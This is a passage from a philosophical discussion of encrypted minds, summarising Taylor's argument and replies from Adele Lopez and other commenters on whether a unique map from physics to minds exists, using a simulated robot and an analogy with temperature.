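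Even with one mind, the trick doesn't give anyone outside a feasible way to compute *h*, because the copy is in the same position as Alice and can't feasibly report what it finds. The trick also relies on the premise that encrypted minds are conscious, since otherwise the copy wouldn't be aware of anything. But if that premise is true, a physical process can feasibly give someone knowledge of the woman's mind. This makes her mind look less like something beyond physics and more like something visible only from certain positions. Another reader reached a similar view without the copy, suggesting that there is more than one direction from which to know everything about the universe.

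Taylor thought this was close to her third option, because an observer who could see from every direction would know more than can readily be worked out from the low-level physics. The physical state would determine all of that knowledge, whether we call it extra information or the same information in another form.

### Whether there is one correct map

All three options assume there is a fact about which map from physics to minds is right. Adele Lopez, another commenter on Taylor's essay, doubts this. She thinks we can see the problem more clearly if we leave consciousness out. Her example is a robot in a simulated room, with sensors and enough logic to draw conclusions from what they detect. We can say that the robot "knows" there is a wall in front of it, and the simulation can run under encryption like any other.

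Lopez expects that many maps would connect the machine's physics to the robot's sensor readings in a suitable way. Some would be so contrived that computing the readings would be infeasible even from the whole of reality. In practice we ignore those maps because they take so long to describe. On this view, nothing in reality singles out one map as correct, and we use the ones we find simple.

Taylor replied that her argument depends on there being a real map, but not on anyone knowing which one it is. She thought that if several maps were equally good, the argument might still work for each of them. Another comment objected that it isn't clear what a uniquely correct map would be. The comment treated the maps as part of how an agent locates itself in the world it believes in.

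Taylor saw a danger of infinite regress. If facts about one agent's beliefs depend on how another agent chooses to interpret her, facts about the second agent's beliefs depend on a third agent's interpretation, and so on. A commenter replied that every agent has to start from its own experience anyway, and that preferring simple maps leaves so little freedom that agents will nearly always agree. The commenter compared this with temperature, which is technically subjective even though all observers with limited knowledge agree on it.

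Observers who prefer simple maps will agree about ordinary computers but may disagree about encrypted ones, and the comparison with temperature shows why. Two people who can't follow individual molecules will measure the same temperature in a cup of tea. Someone who knew the exact motion of every molecule would describe the tea differently and could extract work from it that the other two couldn't. Similarly, for someone who holds the decryption key, the map that reveals the woman is short and quick to use. For everyone else, it requires either a long string of apparently random digits or a search that would never finish.

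Anyone who accepts that result has to say that whether the woman is there depends on who is asking. That is hard to believe of a person in pain, but easier of Lopez's robot, whose knowledge we could treat as a convenient way of describing a machine. Functionalists can avoid this conclusion by treating simplicity as only a guide to the map that matches the machine's organisation. The key-holder and the outsider would then disagree only because one of them lacks evidence.

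This wouldn't remove every choice, because Shagrir's row of gates has two groupings that both match its full behaviour. Taylor's framework allows for this, since a member of *M* can list several minds.

Taylor also recast her argument so that it needed no fixed map. She asked what a thinker with limited computing power, who preferred theories that were both simple and quick to compute, would believe about the world. She expects such a thinker to conclude that reality contains more than small-scale physics, because some large-scale facts that people observe would take too long to derive from it. The time needed would be a good reason to keep those facts in a working description of the world. A chemist keeps temperature in her description for much the same reason, without concluding that the molecular facts are incomplete.
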